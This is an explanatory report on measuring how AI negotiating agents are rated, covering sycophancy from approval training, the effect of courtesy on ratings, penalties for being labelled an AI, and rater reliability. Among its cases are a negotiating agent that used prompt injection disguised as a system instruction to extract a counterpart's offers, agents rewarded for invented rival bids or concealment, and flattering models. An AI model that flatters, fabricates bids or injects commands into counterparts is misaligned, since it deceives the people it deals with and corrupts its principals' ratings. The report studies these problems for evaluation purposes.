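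Later models have the same tendency. Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They still rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

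This is a particular problem for principals' ratings. Suppose a supplier fairly complains that the manufacturer changed its order too late, and agent 3 assures the purchasing manager that the complaint is unreasonable. The manager may rate agent 3 more highly for this, even though it was less cooperative towards the supplier and made him less likely to settle the complaint.

In negotiations with suppliers, agreement can involve more than wording. Agent 3 makes a concession if it accepts that the supplier's costs have risen and raises its offer. If it accepts the point but keeps its offer the same, it may only be flattering her, although acknowledging her point can also help the negotiation.

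Researchers need to vary these features separately to learn which of them people reward. The Program on Negotiation describes a preregistered experiment that separates fluency from warmth. Participants negotiate by chat, some with AI suggestions aimed only at fluency and others with suggestions aimed at warmth or dominance. Comparing these groups could show whether smoother writing improves perceived fairness even without added warmth.

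### How training on approval changes wording

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The usual reward model assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

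$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose A and B have the same content, but A is more courteous and people prefer it 60% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of ln(.60/.40), or about .41. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the odds that the model writes A instead of B change as follows:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \, e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

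Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities before and after training, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ = .1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A model that was equally likely to write either answer would write the courteous one 98% of the time after training. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but the example shows how a mild preference among raters can lead a model to write the courteous answer almost every time.

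Training doesn't reward conduct that raters can't see. If they can't tell an invented rival bid from a real one, both get the same reward, so training doesn't make the honest statement more likely. If the invented bid also sounds more convincing, training makes the agent more likely to invent one.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, excessively flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

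If all twenty purchasing agents are equally courteous, their courtesy can't make suppliers rate one above another, so it can't create a false correlation between the ratings and the game score. It may still push all the ratings towards the top of the scale, where real differences are harder to see. The group should therefore start by checking how much its agents differ in tone. Agents built on the same model can still differ a lot if their principals give them different instructions.

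### The MIT negotiation competition

Vaccaro and colleagues ran a large test of such instructions as a competition at MIT. People wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, for example once as landlord and once as tenant.

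The paper's first version gives a figure of about 120,000 negotiations, which roughly matches the 115,836 in the final round. A later version adds the 64,262 preliminary negotiations, for a total of 180,098. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that the journal *PNAS* has since published the study, with a count of more than 180,000.

GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance (here, firmly advancing one's own interests). One of the researchers also scored a random fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of scores agreed well (.78 for warmth and .76 for dominance, where 1 is the maximum).

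Warm agents left their counterparts with higher subjective value, reached more deals, earned more points in the job and rental negotiations, and created more value for the two sides together. All these effects were significant at the .01 level. Within completed deals, however, warm agents took less for themselves, and warmth had no significant effect on joint value.

Warm agents could earn more overall but less per deal because failed talks earned only 500 points in the job and rental negotiations. For example, if a warm agent closes 80% of its deals at 1,900 points each and a cold agent closes 60% at 2,100, the warm agent averages 1,620 points over all its negotiations and the cold one 1,460. The per-deal comparison also slightly favors the cold agent because it leaves out the counterparts who walked away from that agent, and those may have been the toughest ones.

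The competition can't show that polite wording earns good ratings, partly because of how the researchers defined warmth. When they asked GPT-4.5 to score the prompts, they included advice on "how to enhance counterpart subjective value" as an example of warmth. An agent could therefore get a high warmth score because its author had told it to raise the rating that the study then measured. The entrants also knew that making a good impression would count towards winning.

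The prompts could change what agents offered as well as how they wrote, so the counterparts may have been rating the terms. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of terms, the researchers would have to compare warm and cold messages that contained the same offers.

An agent's conduct can be hard to judge from the impression it leaves. According to MIT Sloan, one entrant told an agent called Therapist 2.0 to put rapport above everything else and to use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value you can". It reached deals, gained a lot for itself, created value for both sides and left its counterparts satisfied. Its listening may well have helped find terms that suited everyone, but a supplier who had confided in it would probably feel differently about the conversation if she read its instructions.

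Another agent, Inject+Voss, used *prompt injection*, which means hiding a command to an AI system in text it reads. It sent its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction, asking for the counterpart's opening, middle and final offers and promising that the answers would stay hidden. Inject+Voss then used the answers to bargain. It was among the best agents at claiming value, but Vaccaro and colleagues report that its counterpart ratings were in roughly the bottom 12%. The low ratings could reflect the deception, or only the victims' unhappiness with their terms.

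### Can agents' ratings stand in for people's?

In the competition, the subjective value ratings came from the opposing agents. The first version of the paper reported that such ratings correlated .54 with people's, using data from a part of the competition where people negotiated with the agents. By then, 259 people had completed 1,550 of these negotiations, or about eight per finalist if spread evenly. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 negotiations per agent.

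The later version uses a different check. The researchers took transcripts from another study in which people had negotiated with other people or with AI systems. They gave each transcript to a separate AI model, without the entrants' prompts, and asked it to answer the questionnaire as if it had been the human negotiator. Its ratings correlated with the real ones at .576 across 228 cases (approximate 95% confidence interval .48 to .66).

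This is a respectable correlation, but it leaves two-thirds of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. It also doesn't cover the agents that gave the ratings used in the competition, which had their own strategies to follow and had just taken part in the talks.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the person and the model had the same transcript, so any agreement between them reflects similar judgement. But some transcripts contained much better deals than others. If people's ratings and the model's ratings each correlated .76 with how good the deal was, and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate about .58 with each other. The model might then predict people's satisfaction with a price quite well without responding to courtesy as they do.

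*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied people and AI agents with partly opposed goals and found a difference of this kind. The researchers ran 2,000 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o played both the AI agent and the user, then had 290 people talk to agents with the same settings. Two of the five scenarios were about job offers, and in the other three the agent had a reason to conceal something. In one scenario, "Public Image", an AI assistant tried to help people make professional connections while hiding that their interests didn't match.

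The researchers varied five features of the agent, including warmth, which they defined as tone and politeness. They set all five features high in one condition and set one feature low in each of the other four conditions. Participants filled in a survey after the conversation, and a model judge rated the transcript.

In the Public Image scenario, greater warmth raised the model judge's score for goal achievement. But people who had talked to the warmer agent rated it as less truthful and felt they had achieved less.

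This evidence is fairly weak, though. Only 58 people took part in the scenario, or about 12 per condition if the researchers divided them evenly. With 12 people meeting a cold agent and 46 meeting a warm one, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues also estimated a whole network of causes and effects at once. Their method gives the relative strength of each link but no significance test for any single effect, and they warn that the links may be unstable in small samples.

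The judge and the people may also have rated different things. The paper describes the judge's measure as how far the agent achieved its social goals, while the survey asked people about their own. If a charming assistant hides a mismatch, it has achieved its goal but the user may not have achieved theirs, so both ratings could be correct.

In the "Benefits" scenario, an AI sales agent could sell more by hiding that a product was unsuitable. Showing some users parts of the agent's internal reasoning also split the truthfulness ratings, raising the model judge's but lowering the users'. The users may have learned from the reasoning that the agent had a motive to mislead them, which would make their lower ratings sensible. The judge may instead have treated the disclosure as a sign of honesty. The study doesn't establish who judged the agent's statements more accurately.

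### What this means for model judges

A model judge whose ratings correlate well with people's overall may still respond to wording differently. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, most correlations between the judge's ratings and people's were positive but weak, and even warmth ratings could diverge. In the Public Image scenario, seeing the agent's reasoning lowered the judge's warmth rating but raised people's.

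Simulated participants can also give misleading results. In the simulated job negotiations, the simulated user's personality had the strongest effects, but with real people the agent's features mattered more. Cohen and colleagues also cite Cui and colleagues (2023), who replicated 156 psychological experiments using language models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but those effects were two to three times as large as in people. A group that tested politeness only on models could therefore get the direction of the effect right but badly overestimate its size.

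Model judges are still useful because they can rate thousands of transcripts. Vaccaro and Curhan recommend combining large sets of AI data with smaller human samples that correct them. For example, suppose a model judge rates 2,000 transcripts and gives polite agents 0.8 points more than curt ones. People also rate 200 of these, chosen at random. On those 200, the judge's gap is 0.7 and the people's gap is only 0.3. The corrected estimate is

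$$0.8 + (0.3 - 0.7) = 0.4$$

The large sample makes the estimate more precise if the judge's ratings track people's well enough, and the small sample corrects for the judge's average error. The correction works only if the small sample is representative. For example, a correction based on friendly price negotiations may be wrong for negotiations in which an agent conceals something.

The correction also only brings the judge's ratings closer to people's. If people overlook errors in confident statements, the corrected judge will reproduce that mistake. For factual questions, such as whether agent 12's rival bid existed, the group should give the judge the manufacturer's files and compare its answers with verified facts. Human ratings are the right standard for questions such as whether suppliers felt respected.

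### When courtesy is part of cooperation

If courtesy affects ratings, the group might want to correct for it, but some courtesy is cooperative conduct. Suppose the supplier asks to deliver on the third of the month. Agent 8 replies that the warehouse is closed that day, apologises and suggests the fifth. The apology makes the message more pleasant, but the reason and the new date help the supplier plan. An analyst who treated the whole message as politeness and corrected for it would remove some of the best evidence of cooperation.

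One way to separate conduct from politeness and fluency is to rewrite each message as a plain list of offers, reasons, questions and commitments. The items on the list should count as conduct on both the treatment view and the conduct view. The two views disagree about the thanks, apologies and compliments that the rewriting removes.

On the treatment view, some of that part belongs in the rating because it affects how the supplier feels, while on the conduct view most of it does not. Both views can count it as uncooperative when an agent calls a supplier incompetent, because insulting her is itself conduct. The two views therefore disagree more about rewarding charm than about penalising rudeness. A rater could reasonably mark an agent down for contempt without giving it extra credit for repeated thanks.

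When a tired human negotiator stays polite, the supplier may fairly take the effort as a sign of goodwill. A language model may be polite because of its training or a line in its prompt, so its politeness is weaker evidence of how it will behave later, even though the supplier's pleasure in the conversation is just as real.

Whether removing courtesy improves or worsens the rating depends on what the group wants to predict. If the manufacturer wants to know which agents will keep suppliers willing to bid, courtesy should stay in the rating, because it may affect whether suppliers bid. If it wants to know which agents keep their promises, courtesy should count only if it helps predict that. The group can check this against delivery and order records after six months.

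### Crossing wording with offers

The group could measure how much wording affects ratings by varying the wording independently of the offer. Suppose the supplier can accept any price above $9.40 and the manufacturer can pay up to $10.40. In the fair version of a transcript, the agent offers $9.90, halfway between the limits. In the unfair version, it offers $9.45, which leaves the supplier five cents of the available dollar. Each version is written once politely and once curtly, making four transcripts.

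The group should assign observers at random to one version each and show them both price limits. They would then rate "The agent offered fair terms" from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). The results fit a simple model:

$$R = b_0 + b_1 F + b_2 P + b_3 FP + \varepsilon$$

*R* is the rating. *F* is ½ for a fair offer and −½ for an unfair one, *P* is ½ for polite wording and −½ for curt wording, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the rating. With this coding, $b_1$ is the average effect of fairness, $b_2$ is the average effect of politeness, and $b_3$, the interaction, is how much the effect of fairness changes when the wording is polite rather than curt.

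Three invented sets of average ratings show how to interpret these numbers:

| | Fixed bonus | Masking | Backfiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and fair | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Curt and fair | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Polite and unfair | 3.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Curt and unfair | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Effect of fairness ($b_1$) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Effect of politeness ($b_2$) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Interaction ($b_3$) | 0 | −0.8 | 1.0 |

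In the "fixed bonus" case, politeness adds 0.8 points to the rating whatever the agent offers. Polite agents therefore score higher than equally fair curt ones, but observers distinguish fair offers from unfair ones just as well.

The "masking" case is more worrying because an agent that makes bad offers gains most from politeness. Fairness changes the rating by 2.0 points when the wording is curt but by only 1.2 when it is polite, so courtesy makes an unfair offer harder to recognise.

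In the "backfiring" case, politeness raises a fair agent's ratings but slightly lowers an unfair agent's, perhaps because observers find the kind words insincere. Something like this may have happened to the warm assistant in the Public Image scenario. The average effect of politeness, 0.3, is misleading here because it combines a gain of 0.8 for the fair agent with a loss of 0.2 for the unfair one. The group should always look at all four averages before interpreting a main effect.

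Observers should also rate a second statement, "The agent treated the supplier courteously". Politeness should raise this rating, and if it doesn't, the edited wording was probably too subtle. An effect of politeness on the rating of the terms is harder to justify, because the price is the same in both versions. With two items, the group can accept the effect of politeness on the courtesy rating and treat any effect on the terms rating as contamination.

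The group should edit transcripts for this test instead of telling agents to be warmer. The test has to separate tone from conduct, and an instruction to be warm may also change an agent's offers. Vaccaro and Curhan, who favour varying warmth through an agent's settings, note that a step from 60 to 70 on a warmth scale may not change behaviour as much as a step from 70 to 80. They also expect results to differ between models. Before the test, someone who doesn't know its purpose should check that the polite and curt versions contain the same offers, reasons and deadlines.

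Detecting the interaction takes far more observers than detecting the main effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average politeness effect of half a standard deviation, the group would need about 32 observers per version, or 128 in total. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 126 per version, or roughly 500 in total. The group also needs to check whether many observers gave the polite, fair version the top mark. If they couldn't rate it any higher, politeness would seem to help fair offers less than unfair ones, which could be mistaken for masking.

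The results would help the group decide how to adjust the twenty agents' ratings. With a fixed bonus, it could subtract the same amount from every polite agent's rating for terms. With masking, subtracting the average effect of 1.2 points would leave polite agents with fair offers rated 0.4 points too low and those with unfair offers rated 0.4 points too high. The group would do better to have observers rate the terms from the plain rewritten list and courtesy from the original messages.

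To find out how wording affects the suppliers themselves, the group could have a second model rewrite an agent's messages in some of the real talks before the supplier sees them, making the wording either plain or courteous without changing the offers. The group should avoid rude wording, because the suppliers haven't agreed to it and the manufacturer will need some of them again next year.

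## Is the same conduct rated differently when the agent is known to be an AI?

A supplier may react differently to a message, even a courteous one, once she knows that a machine wrote it. Suppose agent 8 offers $9.90 a unit for delivery on the fifth, and the manufacturer tells only some suppliers that agent 8 is an AI system. Knowing this could affect their ratings in two ways.

A supplier who knows that Agent 8 is an AI may judge the same offer differently, perhaps because she doubts that a machine can care about her costs, or because people judge machines more by their results, as Hidalgo and colleagues argue. This is a *judging effect*. She may also bargain differently, by asking for more or explaining less. Agent 8 then responds differently, and she rates that changed conduct. This is a *behaviour effect*. A low rating from a supplier who knew about the AI could come from either effect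 or both.

### What the label does to ratings

In an experiment that predates current language models, Ashktorab, Liao and colleagues (2020) had 164 people play a word game with a partner (*Human-AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Game Setting*). People rated partners they believed to be human as more likeable and intelligent than partners they believed to be AI, although the game results did not differ.

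Agents that can hold a conversation don't always get lower ratings. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, had 1,152 students in China play a prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, two players exchange messages, then each chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 70 points each if both cooperate and 40 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 80 and the other player gets 10. Every student played ten rounds, each with a new partner. The partners were either other students or agents built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers told the agents to be cooperative (care about both players' points), selfish (care only about their own) or fair (put themselves first but value fairness).

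Half of the students knew whether they were playing with people or machines. The others knew only that their partners might be either. Afterwards, they rated how cooperative their partners had been, from −3 to 3:

| Partner | Label shown | Label withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Other students | −0.50 | −0.92 |
| Fair agents | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Cooperative agents | 2.66 | 2.54 |
| Selfish agents | −1.36 | −1.62 |

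The label did not lower these ratings or change their order. Students rated the fair and cooperative agents well above other students. This doesn't show a preference for machines, because the cooperative agents broke no agreements, while students who knew they were playing with people broke 45% of theirs.

The comparison between the two columns is weak. The groups with and without the label played in different cities, except for the fair agents. Students without the label could also usually guess what their partners were. When asked on the same scale whether their partners were human, they averaged 1.39 for people and between −1.15 and −1.28 for the three kinds of agent.

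In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people in Osaka bargained over 100 points with either another person or an agent built on GPT-5.4. The two sides took turns making up to three offers, and the points lost value with each rejection. People who bargained with the AI reported less anger, disappointment and confusion, but they may have been calmer because its offers were predictable. The AI opened with an offer of exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 cases, while human offers varied much more.

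In a third group, the AI's earnings could go to another participant. The AI made nearly the same opening offers, but people felt more respected than when its points benefited nobody. This is better evidence that beliefs about an agent affect how people feel about its conduct, although each group had only 26 people.

People may expect worse from an AI than they later experience. Fu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sondern and colleagues in which people who imagined negotiating a job expected less trust and lower subjective value with an AI counterpart, even when it had an avatar.

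### What the label does to behaviour

Researchers call people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people the *machine penalty*. In a study by Wang and colleagues, published in *National Science Review* in 2026, students who saw the AI label cooperated significantly less with cooperative and selfish agents than with each other. They did not cooperate significantly less with fair agents. The cooperative agents got the highest ratings for cooperativeness, but students cooperated less with them than with the fair agents.

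Students agreed to cooperate with the cooperative agents in 81% of rounds, then broke 68% of those agreements. A player who keeps every agreement under those conditions averages

$$.32 \times 70 + .68 \times 10 \approx 29$$

points per agreement. If partners broke only 45% of agreements, as students did with each other, the same player would average 43. A group that judged agents by their points would mark the cooperative agent down for what its partners did.

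Students treated even the fair agents somewhat differently from people. They broke 57% of their agreements with these agents, but reached agreement with them more often than with each other (88% of rounds compared with 76%), which helped offset the broken agreements. The overall difference in cooperation was −0.11 standard deviations (approximate 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.12), so a modest penalty remains possible.

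None of this isolates the effect of the label, because the agents also acted differently from people. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, solved this problem by using only human players. They put 2,234 people in groups of three to divide 12 points worth real money. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", but not their own label.

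In groups that mixed AI and human labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human (£0.73 compared with £0.88). The other players also left them out of deals slightly more often, so they shared in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled as human. Most of the earnings gap came from worse terms, and the gap remained even when all three players agreed. Measuring only how often players were included in deals would therefore miss most of the harm.

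The opening offers show the effect on behaviour directly. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". About 9% of participants later said they had doubted that the AI players were really AI, which may have reduced the difference.

Participants in the study didn't rate their opponents, so it can't show whether they thought less of the AI players. They answered questions about their own behaviour on a six-point scale. They were well aware of the labels (5.52) but only mildly agreed that the labels had changed their strategy (3.81). They were fairly willing to let an AI negotiate for them in future (4.11). The group therefore shouldn't rely on suppliers to say how much an AI label affected them.

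The difference in offers was smaller in the Osaka experiment, where people's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to the AI. People were about equally willing to accept less than half from a human (85%) and from the AI (86%). When the AI's earnings could go to another participant, acceptance rose to 98%, but people did not offer the AI significantly more. The evidence for the rise in acceptance is weaker than the reported p-value below .001 suggests, because the test treated repeated decisions by the same people as independent.

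The purchasing agents also bargain on someone's behalf, so suppliers might treat them better than an AI that bargains for itself. Godazgar and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that the AI players were acting for people. The gap in earnings was £0.15 per round for these AI players and £0.16 for independent ones. This is little sign of an improvement, though the confidence interval does not rule out a modest one.

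The experiments don't support a single correction for the AI label:

| Experiment | Ratings or feelings | Choices and payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Word game (2020) | Lower ratings for supposed AI partners | No difference in game results |
| Wang and colleagues | Higher cooperativeness ratings for fair and cooperative agents than for people | Less cooperation with cooperative and selfish agents |
| Godazgar and colleagues | No ratings of opponents | Lower offers and payoffs for players with the AI label |
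| Fu and colleagues | Less anger and disappointment with the AI | Lower offers to the AI, similar acceptance of its offers |

The group can't work out how many rating points to add back just from knowing that suppliers offer AI agents less. Suppliers may even give their highest ratings to the agent they exploit most.

### How treatment changes an agent's conduct

Players in the group bargaining study didn't know their own labels, so the AI label could affect their conduct only through how others treated them. It may have done so, since provisional agreements broke down 18.0% of the time between two players with the AI label, compared with 13.4% between two with the human label. This comparison is exploratory and mixes groups with different combinations of labels. If the difference is real, judging players by their broken agreements would make some people look less reliable because of a label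 they couldn't see.

Some agents change their conduct more than others in response to how they are treated. When Wang and colleagues had agents play each other, the fair agents cooperated less with selfish partners than with cooperative or fair ones. If suppliers bargain equally hard with every AI, an agent that returns the treatment it gets will become less cooperative, while one that always makes concessions will not. An observer who doesn't know the agents were labelled as AIs will still see those changes in the transcript.

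### Equal and unequal penalties

Whether the judging effect harms a validation study depends on whether it is the same for every agent. Suppose suppliers take one point off an agent's rating if they believe it is an AI, and nothing if they believe it is a person. Four of the twenty agents bargain exactly as they would without a label, and their game scores match their conduct perfectly. But some of them write in a way that makes it easier to guess that they are machines:

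| Agent | Game score | Rating if nobody suspects an AI | Rating if everyone is told | Share who guess if not told | Rating if not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 90% | 3.7 |
| 17 | 70 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 60% | 3.8 |
| 18 | 60 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 19 | 50 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 10% | 3.9 |
| Correlation with game score | | 1.00 | 1.00 | | −.80 |

If the group tells everyone that the agents are AIs, each agent's rating drops by one point and the ranking stays the same. If it tells nobody, agent 16's rating drops by 0.9 points and agent 19's by only 0.1. The correlation then changes from 1.00 to −.80, and the group would conclude that a game that perfectly predicts good conduct predicts bad conduct instead.

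As with any other contaminant, the penalty does most harm when it is related to the game score. Let $x$ be the game score, $C$ the rating without any penalty and $p$ the penalty. Then

$$\text{cov}(x, C - p) = \text{cov}(x, C) - \text{cov}(x, p)$$

A constant penalty has no covariance with anything, so the last term is zero. The game looks worse than it is if high scorers lose more, and can look better if low scorers lose more, because that raises the covariance.

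An equal penalty still matters when the group uses the ratings for something other than ranking agents. If the manufacturer accepts only agents rated at least 3.5, all four would pass without the penalty but only agent 16 would pass with it. A human buyer rated 3.8 would score higher than all four agents, although each would have outscored him if nobody had suspected an AI.

Telling every rater that the agent is an AI won't necessarily lower all agents' ratings equally, because people may object more to some styles in a machine than to others. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, fairness ratings were lower with the label than without it by 0.47 points for selfish agents, 0.24 for cooperative agents and 0.05 for fair agents. This pattern is a reason for caution but not proof of an unequal effect, because the differences between cities could explain it.

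The same experiment hints at unequal penalties in how students behaved towards the agents. Without the label, the gap between students' cooperation with people and with cooperative agents shrank from 0.52 to 0.19 standard deviations, and the gap for selfish agents shrank from 0.97 to 0.46. But the gaps probably shrank partly because students treated each other worse. They broke 55% of their agreements with other students when they weren't sure who was human, compared with 45% when they knew.

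The penalty may also depend on who else is bargaining. In the groups of three, the earnings gap was £0.22 per round when two players had the human label and £0.12 when two had the AI label. An agent that often bargains with people could therefore do worse than an identical agent that mostly bargains with other AI systems.

### Whether to tell the raters

Hiding the label removes the bias only if raters can't guess that the agent is an AI. The three kinds of agent in the prisoner's dilemma were about equally easy to recognise, perhaps because they all used the same model. Twenty purchasing agents built on different models could vary much more in how easy they are to recognise, and that kind of variation ruined the correlation in the example.

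Hiding that the agent is an AI also makes the study less like real use. If the law or the manufacturer's policy requires agents to disclose that they are AI, the group needs to know how suppliers treat agents that do so. Ratings from suppliers who thought they were dealing with a person would measure something else. Wang and colleagues also note that concealing a machine's nature can be seen as deceptive, which is awkward in a study of honest bargaining.

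It makes more sense to tell every supplier, in the same words and before the talks begin, that the agent is an AI. A supplier's discomfort at dealing with a machine belongs in her rating on the treatment view, because it is part of how she feels treated. On the conduct view, the discomfort biases her rating, but it has little effect on the ranking if it is about the same for every agent.

Observers rate a finished transcript, so they can't change what the agent did. The group can withhold the AI label from them and remove any message that reveals it. At the end, the group should ask observers whether they thought the agent was an AI. If they guess correctly for some agents much more often than for others, hiding the label has not worked.

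To measure both effects, the group could randomly disclose the AI in some talks and tell the other suppliers only that the buyer may be a person or an AI. It would need their consent to this beforehand. Different observers would then rate the transcripts with or without the label. Suppose they give these average ratings:

- 3.6 for talks with disclosure, when observers know about the AI
- 4.0 for the same talks, when observers don't know
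- 4.3 for talks without disclosure, when observers don't know

The judging effect is 3.6 − 4.0 = −0.4, because the conduct is identical and only the observers' knowledge differs. The behaviour effect is 4.0 − 4.3 = −0.3, because neither set of observers knows and only the talks differ. Together they lower the rating by 0.7 points.

The group would also have to compare these effects between agents, because an average penalty could hide differences between them. This comparison takes many more observers. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a separate group of 50 observers rates each agent's transcripts in each condition, a difference between two agents' judging effects must be at least about 0.8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A smaller difference could still change the ranking of agents with similar ratings.

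## What does disagreement between raters mean, and how many raters are needed?

Suppose three of fifty observers who read the same transcript rate agent 7's good faith 5, 4 and 2 on a six-point scale. The observer who gave the 2 may be a strict marker, may dislike something about agent 7 in particular, or may have skipped a page. If the observer skipped a page, the group can add observers until such errors average out. But if that observer thinks breaking off talks is unfair and the others don't, the average of 3.7 hides a real difference of opinion.

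### Where the variation comes from

We can write a rating as a sum of several influences:

$$X_{aor} = \mu + A_a + O_{ao} + S_r + T_{ar} + E_{aor}$$

Here $X_{aor}$ is observer *r*'s rating of agent *a* in negotiation *o*, and μ is the average of all ratings. The table explains the other terms. If these terms are unrelated, their variances (the *variance components*) add up to the variance of the ratings. The shares are invented.

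| Source | Example | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (*A*) | Agent 7 generally behaves better than agent 3. | .18 |
| Occasion (*O*) | Agent 7 was less patient than usual in this negotiation. | .12 |
| Rater severity (*S*) | One observer gives every agent a point less than the others do. | .20 |
| Rater-by-agent taste (*T*) | One observer likes agent 4's many questions and another finds them tiresome. | .25 |
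| Error (*E*) | A tired observer missed a message. | .25 |

The usual measure of agreement is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explains one version, ICC(2,1), as the fraction of the variance that comes from real differences between the things people rate. If the group has one transcript for each agent, the transcripts differ because of both the agent and the occasion, so the ICC includes both shares of the variance and is .18 + .12 = .30.

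Another version, ICC(3,1), ignores differences in severity, because a strict observer who rates all twenty agents lowers every agent's score equally. Its value here is .30/.80, or about .38. The group can use this version if the same observers rate every agent. If each agent has its own observers, an agent may come last only because its observers were strict, so .30 is the right figure.

### More observers or more transcripts?

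To find out how to improve its ratings, the group needs more than an ICC. It can use *generalizability theory* to estimate each variance component and then calculate how reliable different designs would be. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that language models recommend, uses the theory to work out whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

The purchasing group has to choose between more observers and more transcripts. If the same observers rate all the agents, the reliability of an agent's average rating is

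$$G = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_O^2/n_o + \sigma_T^2/n_r + \sigma_E^2/n}$$

where $n_o$ is the number of transcripts per agent, $n_r$ the number of observers and $n$ the total number of readings per agent. With the shares above:

| Design for each agent | Readings | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten observers read the same transcript | 10 | .51 |
| Ten observers read a different transcript each | 10 | .74 |
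| Ten observers all read the same four transcripts | 40 | .75 |

When ten observers rate the same transcript, their average has a reliability of .86 as a rating of that transcript. But much of what they agree on is how the agent behaved in that one negotiation. Ten readings spread over ten negotiations measure the agent's general cooperativeness almost as well as forty readings spread over four negotiations.

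### Why suppliers' ratings are harder to interpret

Observers can all read the same transcript, but each supplier has had her own conversation. Suppose one supplier rates agent 3 a 5 and another rates it a 2. The second supplier may be stricter or dislike agent 3's style, or agent 3 may have treated her worse. When each supplier deals with only one agent, no analysis of the ratings alone can separate the effects of strictness, taste, the particular conversation and error.

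The group can still calculate how reliable the averages are. With the same variance shares, one supplier's rating has a reliability of .18, and the average of ten suppliers' ratings has a reliability of .69. Vaccaro and colleagues also relied on separate conversations when they estimated that a reliable ranking would take at least 100 human negotiations per agent.

*The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in workplace ratings. If several peers and one supervisor rate an employee, researchers can separate one peer's opinion from the view peers share, but they can't separate the supervisor's opinion from the view supervisors share. Likewise, the manufacturer has only one purchasing manager, and his ratings may not reflect what principals in general would think.

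It would help if some suppliers negotiated with more than one agent. If one supplier rates agents 3 and 4, and other suppliers rate only one of them, that supplier's ratings give some information about severity. Jackson and colleagues analysed job data with this kind of partial overlap without discarding any ratings. But a supplier who has already dealt with agent 3 may bargain differently with agent 4, so the group should vary the order in which suppliers meet the agents.

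It could also ask observers to read both suppliers' transcripts. If the observers see no difference in how agent 3 behaved, the gap between a 5 and a 2 probably comes from the suppliers.

### How much people agree about conversations

Agreement in recent studies ranges from none to very high. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports single-rater ICCs of .49 to .55 for people's ratings of how well language models interpreted what someone had said. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts rated different aspects of supportive conversations. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement ranged from .29 to .78, with a median of .55. Crowd workers agreed with each other less than the experts did.

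*CLARA* (2026) studies something closer to cooperativeness. Trained experts rated collaboration in ten discussions, and their agreement (alpha) was .73 for conflict, .57 for contribution, .53 for communication and −.09 for compatibility. Agreement may have been higher for conflict than for compatibility because conflict shows in what people say, while raters have to guess whether people are compatible. The overall alpha of .64 could overstate agreement, because combining dimensions can raise alpha if raters merely agree that groups do better on some dimensions than on others.

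The highest figure comes from *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), in which trained annotators rated 200 language-model negotiation dialogues and their averaged ratings had a mean ICC of .91. The purchasing group should expect a lower figure from one observer. If three annotators contributed to each average, for example, the single-rater figure would be about .77. Agreement may also be lower for the packaging talks because they last for weeks, while the rated dialogues were only one turn long. In a separate task on empathy, annotators agreed less about longer conversations, partly because they based their judgements on different turns.

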